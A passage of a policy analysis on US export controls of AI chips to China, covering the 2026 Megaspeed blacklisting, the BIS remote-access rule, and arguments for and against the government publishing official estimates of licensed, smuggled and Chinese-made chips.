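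Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, offered a more innocent explanation. He told Newsweek that officials need time to turn an intelligence tip into something they can act on. That would be a good reason to delay criminal charges, but a weaker one to delay a blacklisting, which requires less proof.

The government moved much faster after The New York Times published the intelligence claims in October 2026. In early November, Bessent confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room, according to a CNN report relayed in *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and BIS released its remote-access rule on 15 November. Senator Pete Ricketts had already proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days when BIS blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board brought Huang back.

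Earlier press reports on the investigation and on the 50,000 unaccounted-for chips had not got Megaspeed blacklisted, so the difference between publication and secrecy does not fully explain what happened in the autumn. By then the story also included a suspected spy and the head of the world's most valuable company.

The blacklisting may also have failed to cover foreign-made goods. McGuire noticed that Commerce had left out a footnote that usually extends such bans to them, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS rejected his reading and said that selling Megaspeed advanced chips was now illegal wherever they were made.

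Classified briefings and press reports both preceded the remote-access rule. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal describing the rule as "long-awaited" and as a sign of the scandal's influence on policy. The rule is 132 pages long, so officials had probably drafted much of it before October, but the scandal may have determined when they released it.

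Commerce cited a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion as its reason for the new licence requirement in five countries, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no number of diverted chips when it announced the rule. Commerce issued the rule without prior notice and comment, which Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, presents as a sign of haste. This is weak evidence of haste because BIS has issued earlier chip rules the same way.

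### Should the government publish an estimate?

The main argument for an official estimate is that officials already use figures in public, but without enough detail for anyone to check them. A definition would have settled much of the confusion over Huawei in June 2025. If Commerce had then published an estimate of "finished Ascend chips, wherever their dies came from, 500,000 to 1 million, 90% interval", analysts could have immediately asked about the TSMC dies and the memory supply. Six months later, officials who believed the figure was "a few million" would have had to explain what had changed.

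Lawmakers would also benefit from a public government estimate. They are about to vote on chip sales and on checks of where chips are located, and most of them have to choose between estimates from a company that wants to sell chips and estimates from researchers who mostly want controls. Members of Congress can get classified briefings, but they can't quote a classified number in a debate or ask an outside expert whether it is plausible.

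One objection to publishing an estimate is that it could expose a source. If smugglers moved 30,000 chips and the government raised its estimate by 30,000 a month later, the smugglers would know that someone had seen them. Rounding helps more with small shipments than with large ones. If a yearly total is rounded to the nearest 100,000, adding 4,000 chips has a 4% chance of changing the published number, while adding 50,000 has a 50% chance. A range based partly on outside research would hide more, because nobody could tell which part of a change came from intelligence.

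Companies could object that a national total would reveal their business. Only Nvidia and AMD appear in the licence figures that the House committee released, so each could subtract its own sales to learn the other's. But the committee has already published buyers' names and quantities, which reveal far more than a total would. Outsiders had also come close to the total. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated in March that the January rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. That was an upper limit rather than a count of approvals, but it was within 15% of the figure the committee later released.

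A more serious danger is that politicians would pressure the people who make the estimate. Regular publication could make a convenient shift, like the one in the official figures for Huawei, look more authoritative than it is. Publishing the method and any disagreements between agencies, like the Army and Navy's dissent over the missile gap, would make such a shift harder to hide.

Error ranges let each side quote the end it likes. With a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, Nvidia could call smuggling minor, and its critics could say that most of China's AI computing is contraband. But people already quote outside estimates selectively, and a single number would mislead readers more.

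The case for publishing is strongest for lawful imports. BIS has the licences and could add confirmed deliveries, and the total would not rely on secret sources. The case is nearly as strong for Chinese production, where officials have already given numbers in public and the dispute is mostly about what they counted. For smuggled chips, the government might reasonably publish only a minimum based on cases it has already disclosed. A full estimate would need a detection rate, and unless the agencies have measured one, their estimate would also be a guess.
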